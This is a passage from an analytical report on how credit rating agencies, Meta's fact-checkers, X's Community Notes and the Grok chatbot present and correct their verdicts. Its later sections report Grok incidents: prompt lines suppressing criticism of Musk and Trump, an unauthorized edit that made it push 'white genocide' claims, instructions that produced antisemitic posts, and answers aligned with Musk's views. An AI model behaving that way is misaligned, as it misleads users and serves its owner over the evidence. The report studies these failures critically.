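The two sides described the settlement differently. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*, an official said S&P had admitted facts showing that it "misrepresented itself to investors and the public". McGraw Hill Financial (2015) told shareholders that the settlement contained "no findings of violations of law". Both statements are defensible. S&P acknowledged the internal decisions about its CDO model and mortgage warnings,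 but no court ruled them illegal, and the agreement records that there was no final decision on the merits. On the same day, the company announced a separate $125 million payment to CalPERS, California's public pension fund, over ratings of three other investments.

The agreement changed little about how S&P would handle its next failure. S&P promised to obey state consumer laws that already applied to it, and to answer the states' questions about possible violations for five years, until 2020. The statement of facts may have been more useful to the public than these promises, because it disclosed what S&P's staff had known.

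### An Australian court examines an AAA

In Australia, investors did get a judgment against S&P, over the same kind of product that Moody's had misrated. ABN Amro designed a CPDO in 2006 and worked out which assumptions would earn it an AAA rating. The notes could insure debt worth up to 15 times the investors' money. At that level, a loss of 6 per cent on the insured debt would wipe out 90 per cent of the investment. The notes would then close, and investors would receive whatever remained after fees.

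To rate such a product, an agency simulates its future many times, typically 100,000, and counts the failures. With a threshold of 0.728 per cent, fewer than 728 may fail. Every simulation uses the same assumptions, so a wrong one affects all 100,000 in the same direction, and running more simulations does not correct the error. An important assumption was the "spread", the yearly price of the insurance as a percentage of the debt insured. The table compares four of S&P's assumptions with Jagot's findings. The results for low spreads and for the gain from renewing contracts come from modelling of the original product, which the Australian notes copied.

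| Assumption | S&P's figure | What Jagot found | Result of changing only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much spreads fluctuate | 15 per cent | The actual average was about 28 per cent | No AAA, even at 25 per cent |
| Spread at the start | 0.36 per cent | 0.294 per cent on the day of the final rating | No AAA |
| How long spreads average only 0.40 per cent | One year | They had been at or below about that level for some time | No AAA if it lasted two years |
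| Gain from renewing contracts | 7 per cent | Defensible, but not cautious | Below investment grade with no gain |

The figure of 15 per cent came from ABN Amro, which repeated it in five written messages. S&P could easily have calculated the true figure but did not. By October 2006, its staff had decided to use 25 per cent in future and had realised that spreads were too low for the standard product to earn an AAA. On 31 October they still gave an AAA to the notes intended for Australia. They treated the notes as a copy of an earlier deal and ran no simulation. A senior analyst who had worked on the ratings wrote that "they had nothing to do with the model!"

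S&P and Moody's each discovered a fault, changed the model for future use and kept the old ratings, all within months of each other. This makes it less likely that the Moody's committee was an isolated group of bad managers. Since both agencies promised objectivity and took fees from issuers, comparing them cannot show whether the promise or the fees mattered more.

LGFS bought A$45 million of the notes and sold about A$16 million of them to 13 councils in New South Wales that later sued. Spreads widened in the financial crisis, and the notes closed in October 2008, returning less than 10 per cent of the councils' money.

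ABN Amro's marketing told investors that an AAA rating meant a modelled default rate below 0.728 per cent, and Jagot found that this was one of the decisive factors for LGFS. This was close to the procedural description that critics of truth-finding language recommend, with an error rate to three decimal places, but the rate was worthless because the assumptions behind it were unreasonable. An error rate calculated from a model should carry much less weight than one counted from past results, and readers may not be able to tell the two apart.

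In Jagot's reading, calling something an expert opinion also makes a promise about how it was reached. By assigning an AAA, S&P told investors that it thought the notes had an "extremely strong" capacity to pay, and implied that it had reasonable grounds for this view and had taken reasonable care in reaching it. She held that none of this was true and that S&P knew it.

Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the decision in 2014. By then S&P accepted that the rating was flawed, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014). The judges held that S&P owed investors a duty of care although it did not know who they were, partly because the councils could not replicate or "second-guess" the rating. People need an oversight mechanism because they cannot do the checking themselves, and here that inability helped make the operator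 liable. The judges considered S&P's disclaimers and still found the company negligent and its rating misleading.

S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each had to cover a third of the councils' losses. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest*, the trial decision is believed to be the first judgment against a rating agency for negligence or misleading conduct. *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors*, by the law firm CMS, notes that investors who can assess the risk themselves, or afford advisers who can, would find such a claim much harder to win.

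### New rules for the agencies

The SEC did not bring a fraud case against Moody's. The error in the Moody's model had come to light in New York, but the committee had met in Europe and the notes had been sold there, so it was unclear whether US law applied. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, closed this gap by allowing American courts to hear the SEC's fraud cases when significant steps in the fraud took place in the United States, or when conduct abroad had a foreseeable and substantial effect there.

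The act also requires agencies to document and enforce internal controls over how they determine ratings, under the supervision of their boards. The SEC had concluded that members of the Moody's committee believed they could break the company's rules without anyone noticing, and nobody did notice until a newspaper called. In August 2014, the SEC added requirements on conflicts of interest and the integrity of rating methods. One requires ratings to come with a statement that other business activities did not influence them. S&P had tried to dismiss this kind of promise as puffery, but the statement makes it a specific claim about a particular rating. Investigators can check that claim when a rating fails, although the statement does not make the rating more likely to be correct.

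A regulation covering ratings issued after June 2013 gave European investors a possible claim. CMS wondered how many investors, if any, would use it. *Liability of credit rating agencies* (De Bruyne, 2016) observed that investors were still trying to hold agencies to account in court three years later.

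## Human fact-checkers, their corrections and their legal defence

Professional fact-checkers publish their reasons along with their verdict on a claim, so readers can see more of their work than investors can see of what goes into a credit rating. Their verdicts had the most effect on Facebook, which could respond by putting a warning on a post and showing it to fewer people. When a journalist sued over two of these warnings, Facebook's parent company, Meta, defended them as opinion, much as the credit rating agencies had defended their ratings.

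### How a claim becomes a label

According to the order in *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), Meta used signals such as users' complaints to send suspicious Facebook posts to independent fact-checking organisations, which could also find posts themselves. Lead Stories, one of the American companies that Meta paid for this work, says in *Context Matters* (2022) that it mainly looks for checkable content that is both viral and harmful. Its definition of harm includes a "distorted understanding of current events", which could cover most popular falsehoods. Staff therefore have wide discretion over which claims to check, and their choices can be biased even if every verdict is right.

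The fact-checker then gathers evidence by calling sources, consulting public data or authenticating images. Someone has to decide which experts to call and exactly what the post claims, and the claim is harder to identify when the post is a long video.

Meta offered six ratings for the verdict: False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire and True. "Missing Context" was for content that "may mislead without additional context", and it could apply to a post with no false statements. Lead Stories gives the example of a report that witnesses saw a man with an axe near a deadly house fire, with no mention that he was a fireman. A fact-checker who applies this rating is predicting how readers will understand the post. A survey could test that prediction, but a fact-checker working at the speed of social media will usually rely on judgement.

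Meta, not the fact-checker, then applied the label and decided the consequences. Under its published policy, it showed posts rated False, Altered or Partly False to fewer people and restricted pages that repeatedly shared False or Altered material. It told the public that fact-checkers would "review content, check its facts, and rate its accuracy". This description, which included no error rate, sounds like a promise to find the truth.

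With so many choices involved, it matters how often two fact-checkers would reach the same verdict. A raw percentage can make agreement look better than it is, because fact-checkers look for falsehoods and so give one verdict most of the time. Suppose two of them each rate 80 per cent of claims false and 20 per cent true. If they assigned those verdicts at random, they would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, a common measure called Cohen's kappa gives

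(0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5,

so they have achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

### The corrections rule

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, sets the profession's main standards. Facebook made signing the IFCN's code a minimum condition for joining its fact-checking programme, according to the IFCN (2016). Poynter lists five commitments: one to non-partisanship and fairness, three to transparency about funding, methods and sources, and one to honest corrections. None requires members to publish an error rate. External assessors review each member every year.

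The corrections rule, as worded in FIJ's *The full text of the five key principles* (2025), applies when "credible evidence proves they have made a mistake worthy of correction". Signatories must then correct the mistake openly and try to ensure that users see the new version. Dubawa, another signatory, also promises in its *Corrections Policy* to explain what changed, why and when. These are good rules for correcting and disclosing a mistake, but the organisation itself normally decides whether it has made one.

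The International Fact-Checking Network's *Complaints Policy* says that the network "is not an appeals body". It will consider whether a member has broken the code, and its penalties range from a private discussion to expulsion. Expelled members must wait at least two years to reapply. In one case, the network investigated whether Health Feedback, part of the French non-profit Science Feedback, had been partisan in checking a video. It brought in an outside academic who had never campaigned on either side of the abortion debate. He found the conclusions fair and accurate, which answered a question about accuracy although the complaint was about neutrality.

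### The BMJ's complaint

On 2 November 2021, the medical journal *The BMJ* published a whistleblower's allegations of poor practice at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the 153 sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Lead Stories published a fact-check eight days later and rated the article "Missing Context".

*Facebook versus the BMJ* (Coombes and Davies, 2022), the journal's own account, reports that Facebook users who shared the article then saw a warning that it "could mislead people". Facebook also told them that people who repeatedly shared "false information" might have their posts moved lower in the news feed. The administrators of one group received a message calling a post that linked to the article "partly false", a harsher rating than the one Lead Stories says it gave. The fact-check wrongly called *The BMJ* a "news blog", and its web address included "hoax-alert".

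Lead Stories did not identify a false statement in the article, and argued that it did not need to. It pointed to posts that wrongly took the article as evidence of fraud by Pfizer, and to a French politician who cited it to demand that France suspend the vaccine. It also noted that *The BMJ* had contacted Ventavia and Pfizer only after publication. Miguel Hernán, an epidemiologist at Harvard, had separately criticised the journal for not saying at the start that the problems affected only three sites.

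These examples are enough to justify "Missing Context" as Meta defined it, because some readers plainly were misled. But almost any widely shared article about vaccines will mislead somebody, and the examples don't show how common the misreading was among the people behind this article's 120,000 or so likes, shares and comments, or justify the word "hoax".

Meta's rules let a publisher appeal to the fact-checker within a week of being notified. Lead Stories described the process as sending an email. *The BMJ* tried three organisations, each of which controlled only part of the outcome.

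| Organisation | What it controlled | Its response to *The BMJ* |
|---|---|---|
| Lead Stories | The rating and the fact-check | Refused to remove the fact-check, and referred complaints about Facebook's messages to Facebook |
| Meta | The wording of the label and the penalties | Said that publishers should appeal to the fact-checker |
| IFCN, through Poynter | Membership of the code | Referred the journal to Facebook |

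In December, the editors wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The BMJ's *Editors ask Mark Zuckerberg to correct errors* summarises their demands, which included removing the label and reconsidering Meta's whole approach to fact-checking. Lead Stories defended its verdict the next day. On 19 January 2022, ten weeks after the fact-check, readers were still having trouble sharing the article. Nobody had withdrawn the verdict, so people who had seen it had no correction to read.

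The journal also complained to Poynter that Lead Stories had broken its commitment to non-partisanship, partly because its fact-check noted that the whistleblower did not "express unreserved support for covid vaccines". This turned a dispute about the accuracy of a label into one about the fact-checker's neutrality. The code encourages this, because the IFCN accepts complaints about breaches of its principles but leaves disputed verdicts to the fact-checker.

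Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, got a quicker but less informative response from Instagram, also owned by Meta. For two weeks, users who tried to tag Cochrane saw a message saying it had broken the rules on false content. Instagram restored normal service after Cochrane complained publicly, but did not explain what had gone wrong, so nobody outside Meta could tell whether the mistake was isolated or affected many accounts. Cochrane suspected an automated system.

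### Stossel v. Meta

John Stossel, an American journalist with more than a million Facebook followers, sued Meta and Science Feedback for defamation in September 2021. The Climate Litigation Database's *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc* records that he sought more than $1 million for his losses and more than $1 million in punitive damages.

In the first of his two videos, Stossel argued that bad policies were the biggest cause of California's 2020 forest fires, though he accepted that climate change had made them worse. Facebook labelled the video "Missing Context" and linked to an article on Science Feedback's website, Climate Feedback. The article gave the claim as "Forest fires are caused by poor management. Not by climate change" and called it misleading. Stossel said he had never claimed that. In the second video, he criticised "environmental alarmists". Facebook labelled that video "Partly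 False Information" and told users that it had "some factual inaccuracies", which Stossel denied.

He alleged that the second label cut his monthly advertising revenue by nearly half. He also said Facebook had notified him that fewer people were seeing the first video because of its "Missing Context" rating. Lead Stories later cited Meta's policy to argue that this rating only added a label. Meta may have changed the policy in between, or the notice may have been wrong. A Lead Stories writer told *The BMJ* that he believed the rating did not reduce distribution but added, "I may be wrong", so even a writer at the organisation choosing the ratings was unsure of their effect.

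In its court filing, Meta argued that the labels "constitute protected opinion". It added that it used independent fact-checkers to avoid becoming "the arbiter of truth" (The Post Millennial, *Facebook admits its fact checks are just statements of opinion*).

Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed the case in October 2022. She held that a rating reflects a subjective judgement about how accurate and reliable a post is, and that calling the process a "fact-check" does not turn the result into "an actionable statement of objective fact". The test is what a statement means in context. On the fire video, she added that the text attributed the claim to the video, not to Stossel, and that what a video means is a matter of interpretation. Both labels also linked to articles that explained the reviewers' reasons, and Stossel had not identified a false fact in either article. US law usually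 protects an opinion if the speaker discloses the facts behind it and those facts are true.

The last reason is the most convincing. "Some factual inaccuracies" sounds provable, so DeMarchi's view that it was incapable of proof is hard to accept on the words alone. But several of the linked article's criticisms were evaluative. It called one statement about sea levels "imprecise and misleading" and accused a speaker of "cherry-picking" data on hurricanes. Those criticisms may well be right, but most users would expect "factual inaccuracies" to mean plain errors. This mismatch helped Meta in court and made the label less informative for users.

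### Whether a verdict is an opinion

Critics took Meta's defence as an admission that its fact-checks were opinion. In *Facebook troubles at the Ministry of Truth*, Cohen (2021) objects that Facebook presents verdicts as facts and attaches penalties to them, then calls them opinions when somebody sues. Stossel's lawyers told the court that he would not have sued if the defendants had told the public what they were now arguing. Judge DeMarchi replied in a footnote that Stossel had cited no legal authority requiring the defendants to mark their labels as opinion.

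In *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations*, law professor Goldman agrees that the ruling may baffle people who aren't lawyers. Goldman compares it to puffery, which courts dismiss even with persuasive evidence that it influenced customers. Goldman also wonders whether a survey would find that users read the labels as fact or as opinion.

The best reply to the critics is that defamation law treats a judgement nobody can prove false as "opinion", even if it rests on careful research. Courts have long protected such judgements, and DeMarchi cited a 1994 decision that gave book reviewers similar freedom. Meta was therefore not admitting that its fact-checkers had made things up.

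Some fact-checking labels are factual claims that a court can test. The US Supreme Court held in 1990 that an opinion can imply a factual claim, and a Delaware judge applied that principle in 2021, when the commentator Candace Owens sued Lead Stories for marking her post about COVID-19 deaths "False" and "Hoax Alert". The judge treated "Hoax Alert" as exaggeration, comparing it to a 1970 case in which a newspaper had reported people calling a developer's negotiating position "blackmail". But he tested "False" against the evidence. Owens had written that obesity was the leading cause of death in America, while her own tweet, included in the same post, said it was heart disease. She lost because she had not shown that the label was untrue. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Owens v. Lead Stories, LLC* (2022).

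A fact-checker may therefore have to defend a verdict of "False" on its merits, but can more easily call "Missing Context" an interpretation. As with S&P's promises, the vaguer wording carries less legal risk. Goldman also warns that explanations attract lawsuits, which gives platforms a reason to explain less. In Stossel's case, though, the detailed articles behind the labels helped the defendants win.

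### The end of Meta's programme

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and move to Community Notes, which users write and rate. Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created.

Withdrawal elsewhere was slower. In August, the news agency AFP (2025) told Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, that it had checked more than 30 claims about the arrest of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. Almost all the false or misleading posts had circulated on Facebook. By December, AFP (2025) was describing a "progressive withdrawal" from the programme. Its tone was conciliatory, and it noted that fact-checkers and Community Notes both aimed to add context.

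Lead Stories had already answered the charge of censorship during its dispute with *The BMJ*, arguing that censorship removes information while a label adds it. This defence is fair when a label does nothing else, but weaker when the rating also led Meta to show the post to fewer people, although Meta, not the fact-checkers, imposed that penalty.

The promise of neutrality probably did more than errors to end the programme. Zuckerberg complained about bias, not about how many verdicts were wrong. Individual mistakes gave critics examples, but a fact-checker can't prove its neutrality by correcting them. Suppose 70 of an organisation's 100 fact-checks concern one party. The organisation may be biased, or that party's supporters may have shared more viral falsehoods. Readers can't tell which from the published verdicts, because fact-checkers choose their claims instead of sampling them at random.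 An organisation that regularly checked a random sample of viral posts, and had outsiders recheck its verdicts, would have had a better answer to the accusation.

The main rival explanation is political. Meta made its announcement less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and his supporters had long accused fact-checkers of bias. If Meta mainly wanted better relations with the new government, it might have ended the programme no matter how accurate the fact-checks were or how modestly they were described. The broken promise of neutrality would then have been a convenient reason to give.

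## Automated fact-checking on social media

When Meta dropped its American fact-checkers in 2025, it adopted the algorithm that Elon Musk's social network X already used for Community Notes. Volunteers write short corrections to posts, and X displays a correction only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. For a faster check, anyone on X can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), usually posts an answer underneath in about a minute.

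The owner describes Grok and Community Notes differently. SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* presents Grok as an assistant designed "to maximize truth and objectivity", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. X's guide describes Community Notes in terms of procedure, explaining which notes are eligible for display and how ratings count, and a successful note is labelled "Helpful" rather than "true". Since both systems run on the same platform and often deal with the same posts, they are easier to compare with each other than pollsters and credit rating agencies are.

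### How Community Notes scores a note

Raters mark each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X simply averaged these marks, whichever political side had more raters would decide what everyone saw. Instead, the algorithm predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n* as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ, a number the algorithm infers from past ratings. In practice, negative values go with left-leaning raters and positive values with right-leaning ones. The note's slant on the same scale is fₙ, so the product fᵤ × fₙ raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains.

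The algorithm chooses all these values to make the following total as small as possible, adding it up over every rating:

(rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + 0.15(μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first term is the squared gap between the real rating and the prediction. The other two penalise large values, and the penalty on iₙ is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints. If shared politics can explain a note's support, the algorithm therefore attributes the support mainly to politics and gives the note little credit. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) lists the main conditions for display, which are that iₙ must be at least 0.40 and fₙ must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

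The table compares two imaginary notes, assuming a baseline of 0.3 and raters of average leniency.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, iₙ | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Slant, fₙ | 0.7 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from a right-leaning rater (fᵤ = 0.6) | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Predicted rating from a left-leaning rater (fᵤ = −0.6) | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Average if 90 per cent of raters lean right | 0.79 | 0.72 |

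The partisan note has the higher average, but X would display only the bridging note.

The penalty also makes notes wait for ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If r̄ is a note's average rating after subtracting the baseline, leniency and viewpoint, and k is the number of ratings, then

iₙ ≈ r̄ × k ÷ (k + 9).

A note with an r̄ of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an r̄ of 0.5 needs 36. Of about 530,000 undisplayed notes that met the other main conditions, a third had a high enough r̄ but too few ratings. X in effect abstains on these notes, and most will never get a decision because raters soon move on to newer posts.

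### Why "helpful" is not "true"

No term in the equation represents truth. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters share a mistaken belief, or trust the same unreliable source, they can both rate a false note highly. A correct note about abortion or immigration can fail because one side dislikes it. Raters also favor clear writing and a neutral tone, which a false note can have. Laprevotte points out that nobody has a formal account of what this kind of ranking guarantees.

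Agreement between opponents may still be a good sign of accuracy. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But there is plenty of authoritative evidence about vaccines, and the figure doesn't count the false posts about them that never got a note.

Community Notes also has no way to tell readers that a post is true. Contributors may write a note classifying a post as "not misleading", but X does not display it, no matter how many people find it helpful. X stopped giving these notes a status in March 2022, explaining that raters often thought the posts didn't need a note. Later that year it let them receive other statuses, but not "Helpful". Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found the filter in X's public code that excludes them. A post without a displayed note may therefore be true, false but overlooked,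 or the subject of a good note that one side rejected. Readers learn too little from a missing note for the system to count as truth-tracking for most purposes.

### What users get when they ask

Wack and Warren collected a tenth of the replies from January and February 2026 that asked Grok about a post using phrases such as "is this true". After they removed deleted posts and replies within conversations, 29,294 questioned posts remained. Grok judged 19,042 of them true or false, and 51.4 per cent of those verdicts were "true". Only 3.3 per cent of the questioned posts displayed a Community Note.

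The 51.4 per cent suggests that people doubt accurate posts about as often as false ones, provided Grok's verdicts are roughly right. The figure doesn't show whether they are, since a coin toss would also call about half the posts true. As a check, Wack and Warren ran a sample of the posts through a model from another AI company, Perplexity. Among the claims it could resolve, it agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. This agreement is reassuring only if the two systems make different mistakes. In June 2025, according to NewsGuard, the X accounts of both Grok and Perplexity confirmed a false claim that China had flown military aid to Iran.

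Most users can't easily check Grok's reasoning. Only 30.4 per cent of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. Human fact-checkers who sign their profession's code have to show their sources.

Grok was much faster than Community Notes. Its median reply time was 59 seconds, whereas the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post. Community Notes displayed notes on only 7.0 per cent of the posts that Grok rated false, though this was higher than the 1.6 per cent for posts that Grok rated true.

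These coverage figures make Grok look somewhat better than it is. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that Grok's replies rarely reached many people besides the person who had asked. Everyone who sees a post can read a note displayed under it, so a wrong note misleads more people than a wrong reply. This is a reason for X to be slower and stricter in displaying notes.

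### How accurate are the verdicts?

The best-known accuracy figure for Grok comes from Renault and colleagues, who hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. In the September 2026 version of their study, as Wack and Warren report, Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9 per cent of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3 per cent of the time, so a professional in Grok's place would have scored barely higher. The 57.9 per cent figure therefore does not by itself show that Grok is wrong about two times in five.

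A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose every claim is either true or false, and each fact-checker is right with probability p, independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.593, which gives p ≈ 0.72.

If Grok is right with probability g, it agrees with a fact-checker when both are right or both are wrong:

0.72g + 0.28(1 − g) = 0.579, which gives g ≈ 0.68.

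On these assumptions, 57.9 per cent agreement means Grok is right about 68 per cent of the time, not far behind the professionals. But these assumptions are generous. If the fact-checkers tend to make the same mistakes, they are less accurate than their agreement suggests. If they disagreed because many posts had no clear answer, neither their accuracy nor Grok's is meaningful on those posts.

An earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts. Grok agreed with fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time, a significant gap of 9.5 points. In the later version, which used 188 posts, the gap was 1.4 points. With a sample that size, a percentage near 58 has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so Grok could still be several points worse than a professional fact-checker, or slightly better. Grok-3 dates from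 February 2025, so none of these figures describes the current model.

Tests of chatbots produce different error rates because they measure different things. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, so answering "False" when PolitiFact had chosen "Pants on Fire" counted as wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections from four chatbots, including Grok, contained at least one factual error. There are more chances for error in a long answer than in a one-word verdict. An operator who wanted to publish an error rate for Grok would first have to decide what counts as an error and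 which kinds of posts to include.

### AI-written notes

Since 2025, X has let people run AI systems that write Community Notes, which humans still rate. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one of these systems and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. After enough users had flagged a post, Grok searched for evidence and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note. It wrote no note for 29.0 per cent of the posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and for 6.9 per cent because there was too little evidence.

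The system wrote 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Together the notes received 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

Despite their better ratings, only 13.07 per cent of the AI notes were shown under the post, compared with 18.02 per cent of the human notes. The most likely reason is that AI writers had to wait for users to flag a post, so they usually started later and their notes received fewer ratings, a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. The algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes,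 at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

None of these ratings measures accuracy. Raters can choose tags to explain a mark, and they credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58 per cent against 51) and found them less argumentative. But among the less favourable ratings, the tag "incorrect" was about as common for AI notes (24.0 per cent) as for human ones (22.6). Raters were much more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the system had taken a joke literally. To find out whether AI notes are more accurate, Li and Bakker would have needed experts to check the notes without knowing who wrote them.

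The results come from one carefully built system, but AI writers are already changing Community Notes. Indicator found that AI writers' share of the notes rated helpful rose from 11 per cent in December 2025 to about 18 per cent in January. Eight AI bots were writing half of all notes by May, according to a later Indicator headline that Li and Bakker cite. If those bots use similar models or search tools, one blind spot could affect thousands of notes. Grok, a supposedly separate checker, supplied the evidence for Li and Bakker's notes, and 2.6 per cent of the human notes cited it too.

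### How xAI explained Grok's failures

Grok's best-known failures came from its system prompt, the instructions xAI gives it before every conversation. In February 2025, users noticed a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the line, and Babuschkin pointed out that users could find it because the company left its prompts visible.

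On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted in full, xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and staff a monitoring team around the clock. It hoped that publishing the prompts would strengthen trust in Grok "as a truth-seeking AI". It did not name the person responsible or explain how the change had got past the checks.

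Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, which was more detailed than its previous one. xAI said an update had brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Its engineers removed lines one at a time and concluded that certain ones, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", had led Grok to imitate extremist posts. The company apologised, published the new prompt, and said it had removed the old code and restructured the entire system.

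This was a better incident response than anything Moody's did about its coding error. But Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Publishing its prompts had been the company's main remedy after May, and it had not shown the public the instructions that caused the July failure. That month, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), released by Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked which of the checks promised in May the company had put in place.

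Later in July, xAI disclosed that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and aligned its answer with that. This failure directly undermined the claim to objectivity. According to Willison, xAI's remedy was to add another instruction to the prompt, requiring answers to come from independent analysis.

The company could also shift Grok's answers on purpose. According to The Decoder, *The New York Times* tested Grok and found that by 11 July, changes to the prompt had pushed its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The answers still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, so the prompt did not fully determine them. Some of the questions were matters of opinion, but on factual questions, a verdict that changes with the instructions and not with the evidence is not tracking the truth.

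A more trivial failure followed in August 2026, when some users of Grok's own website received paragraphs of gibberish. xAI did not respond to journalists from TechCrunch. Сизов (2026) relays their report in Ukrainian in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* ("Grok keeps sending users nonsense"). Users who complained, and who might have expected a human explanation, instead got an automatically generated reassurance from Grok's account on X that this was a rare, temporary glitch and that the company's status page showed no incident.

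When Grok failed in 2025, xAI mostly blamed one person or one fault and announced a fix, as one would expect of an operator that promises truth. The faults were real, and all of these failures were breakdowns, not expected errors. But three of them came through Grok's prompt within five months, which suggests a problem with how xAI controlled the prompt. None of xAI's statements addresses cases where Grok is working normally and calls a true post false.

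### What happens when a note fails

Community Notes has no equivalent of xAI's apologies, because a failed note rarely causes a dramatic event. When ratings turn against a note, the algorithm withdraws it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2 per cent later disappeared.

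Some of those notes may have disappeared because they were wrong, but Chuai and colleagues found signs that hostile ratings also played a substantial part. Once a note became visible, many more people rated it. Those whose past ratings resembled the writer's became more favourable, while those with opposing views became more hostile. Notes on health, politics and posts by influential users were especially likely to disappear, although false claims in these categories can do the most harm.

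Losing "Helpful" status therefore does not work as a correction, because a note's disappearance shows only that raters no longer agree on it and doesn't explain what was wrong. X now locks a note's status two weeks after it is written, so even decisive evidence that emerges in the third week won't remove a false note. The procedure also doesn't protect notes from organised attack. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 per cent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

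Outsiders know this because X publishes the notes, the ratings, the history of each note's status and the scoring code. The release that Wack and Warren used contained more than 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings. Laprevotte used the same kind of data to test a different display rule on 857,256 past notes. Under that rule, X would have published 35,945 more of them, and raters found these about as helpful as the notes published only under X's rule. Publishing the data makes weaknesses harder for X to hide, though it has not fixed every one that researchers have found.

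Anyone can read Grok's replies on X too, and Wack and Warren gathered thousands of them. The instructions and the model behind the replies are harder to inspect. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed that the company had last updated its published prompts on 18 November 2025, although it had released Grok 4.5 that July. Either the company had kept the same prompts for ten months, even after releasing a new model, or it had stopped publishing the changes.

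### Descriptions or designs?

The designs of Grok and Community Notes explain more of the difference in how their failures are handled than their descriptions do, although the difference is consistent with both. Changing one line in a prompt can alter all of Grok's answers overnight. If the change is a mistake, the failure is sudden and has one traceable cause, so even a company that had promised nothing would probably say who or what was to blame and announce a fix. Community Notes spreads the decision over thousands of raters, so its failures build up slowly and there is seldom anyone to blame.

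xAI's openness is a better test, because the company could have been open under any slogan. Its openness varied even though it called Grok "truth-seeking" throughout. In February 2025 users could read the prompts, in May xAI formally promised to publish them, in July the published version lacked a crucial line, and in November the updates stopped. The unchanged description can't explain those changes, but commercial secrecy, haste and staff turnover are all plausible causes. Community Notes began in 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch, before Musk bought the company, so he inherited its modest wording along with its structure.

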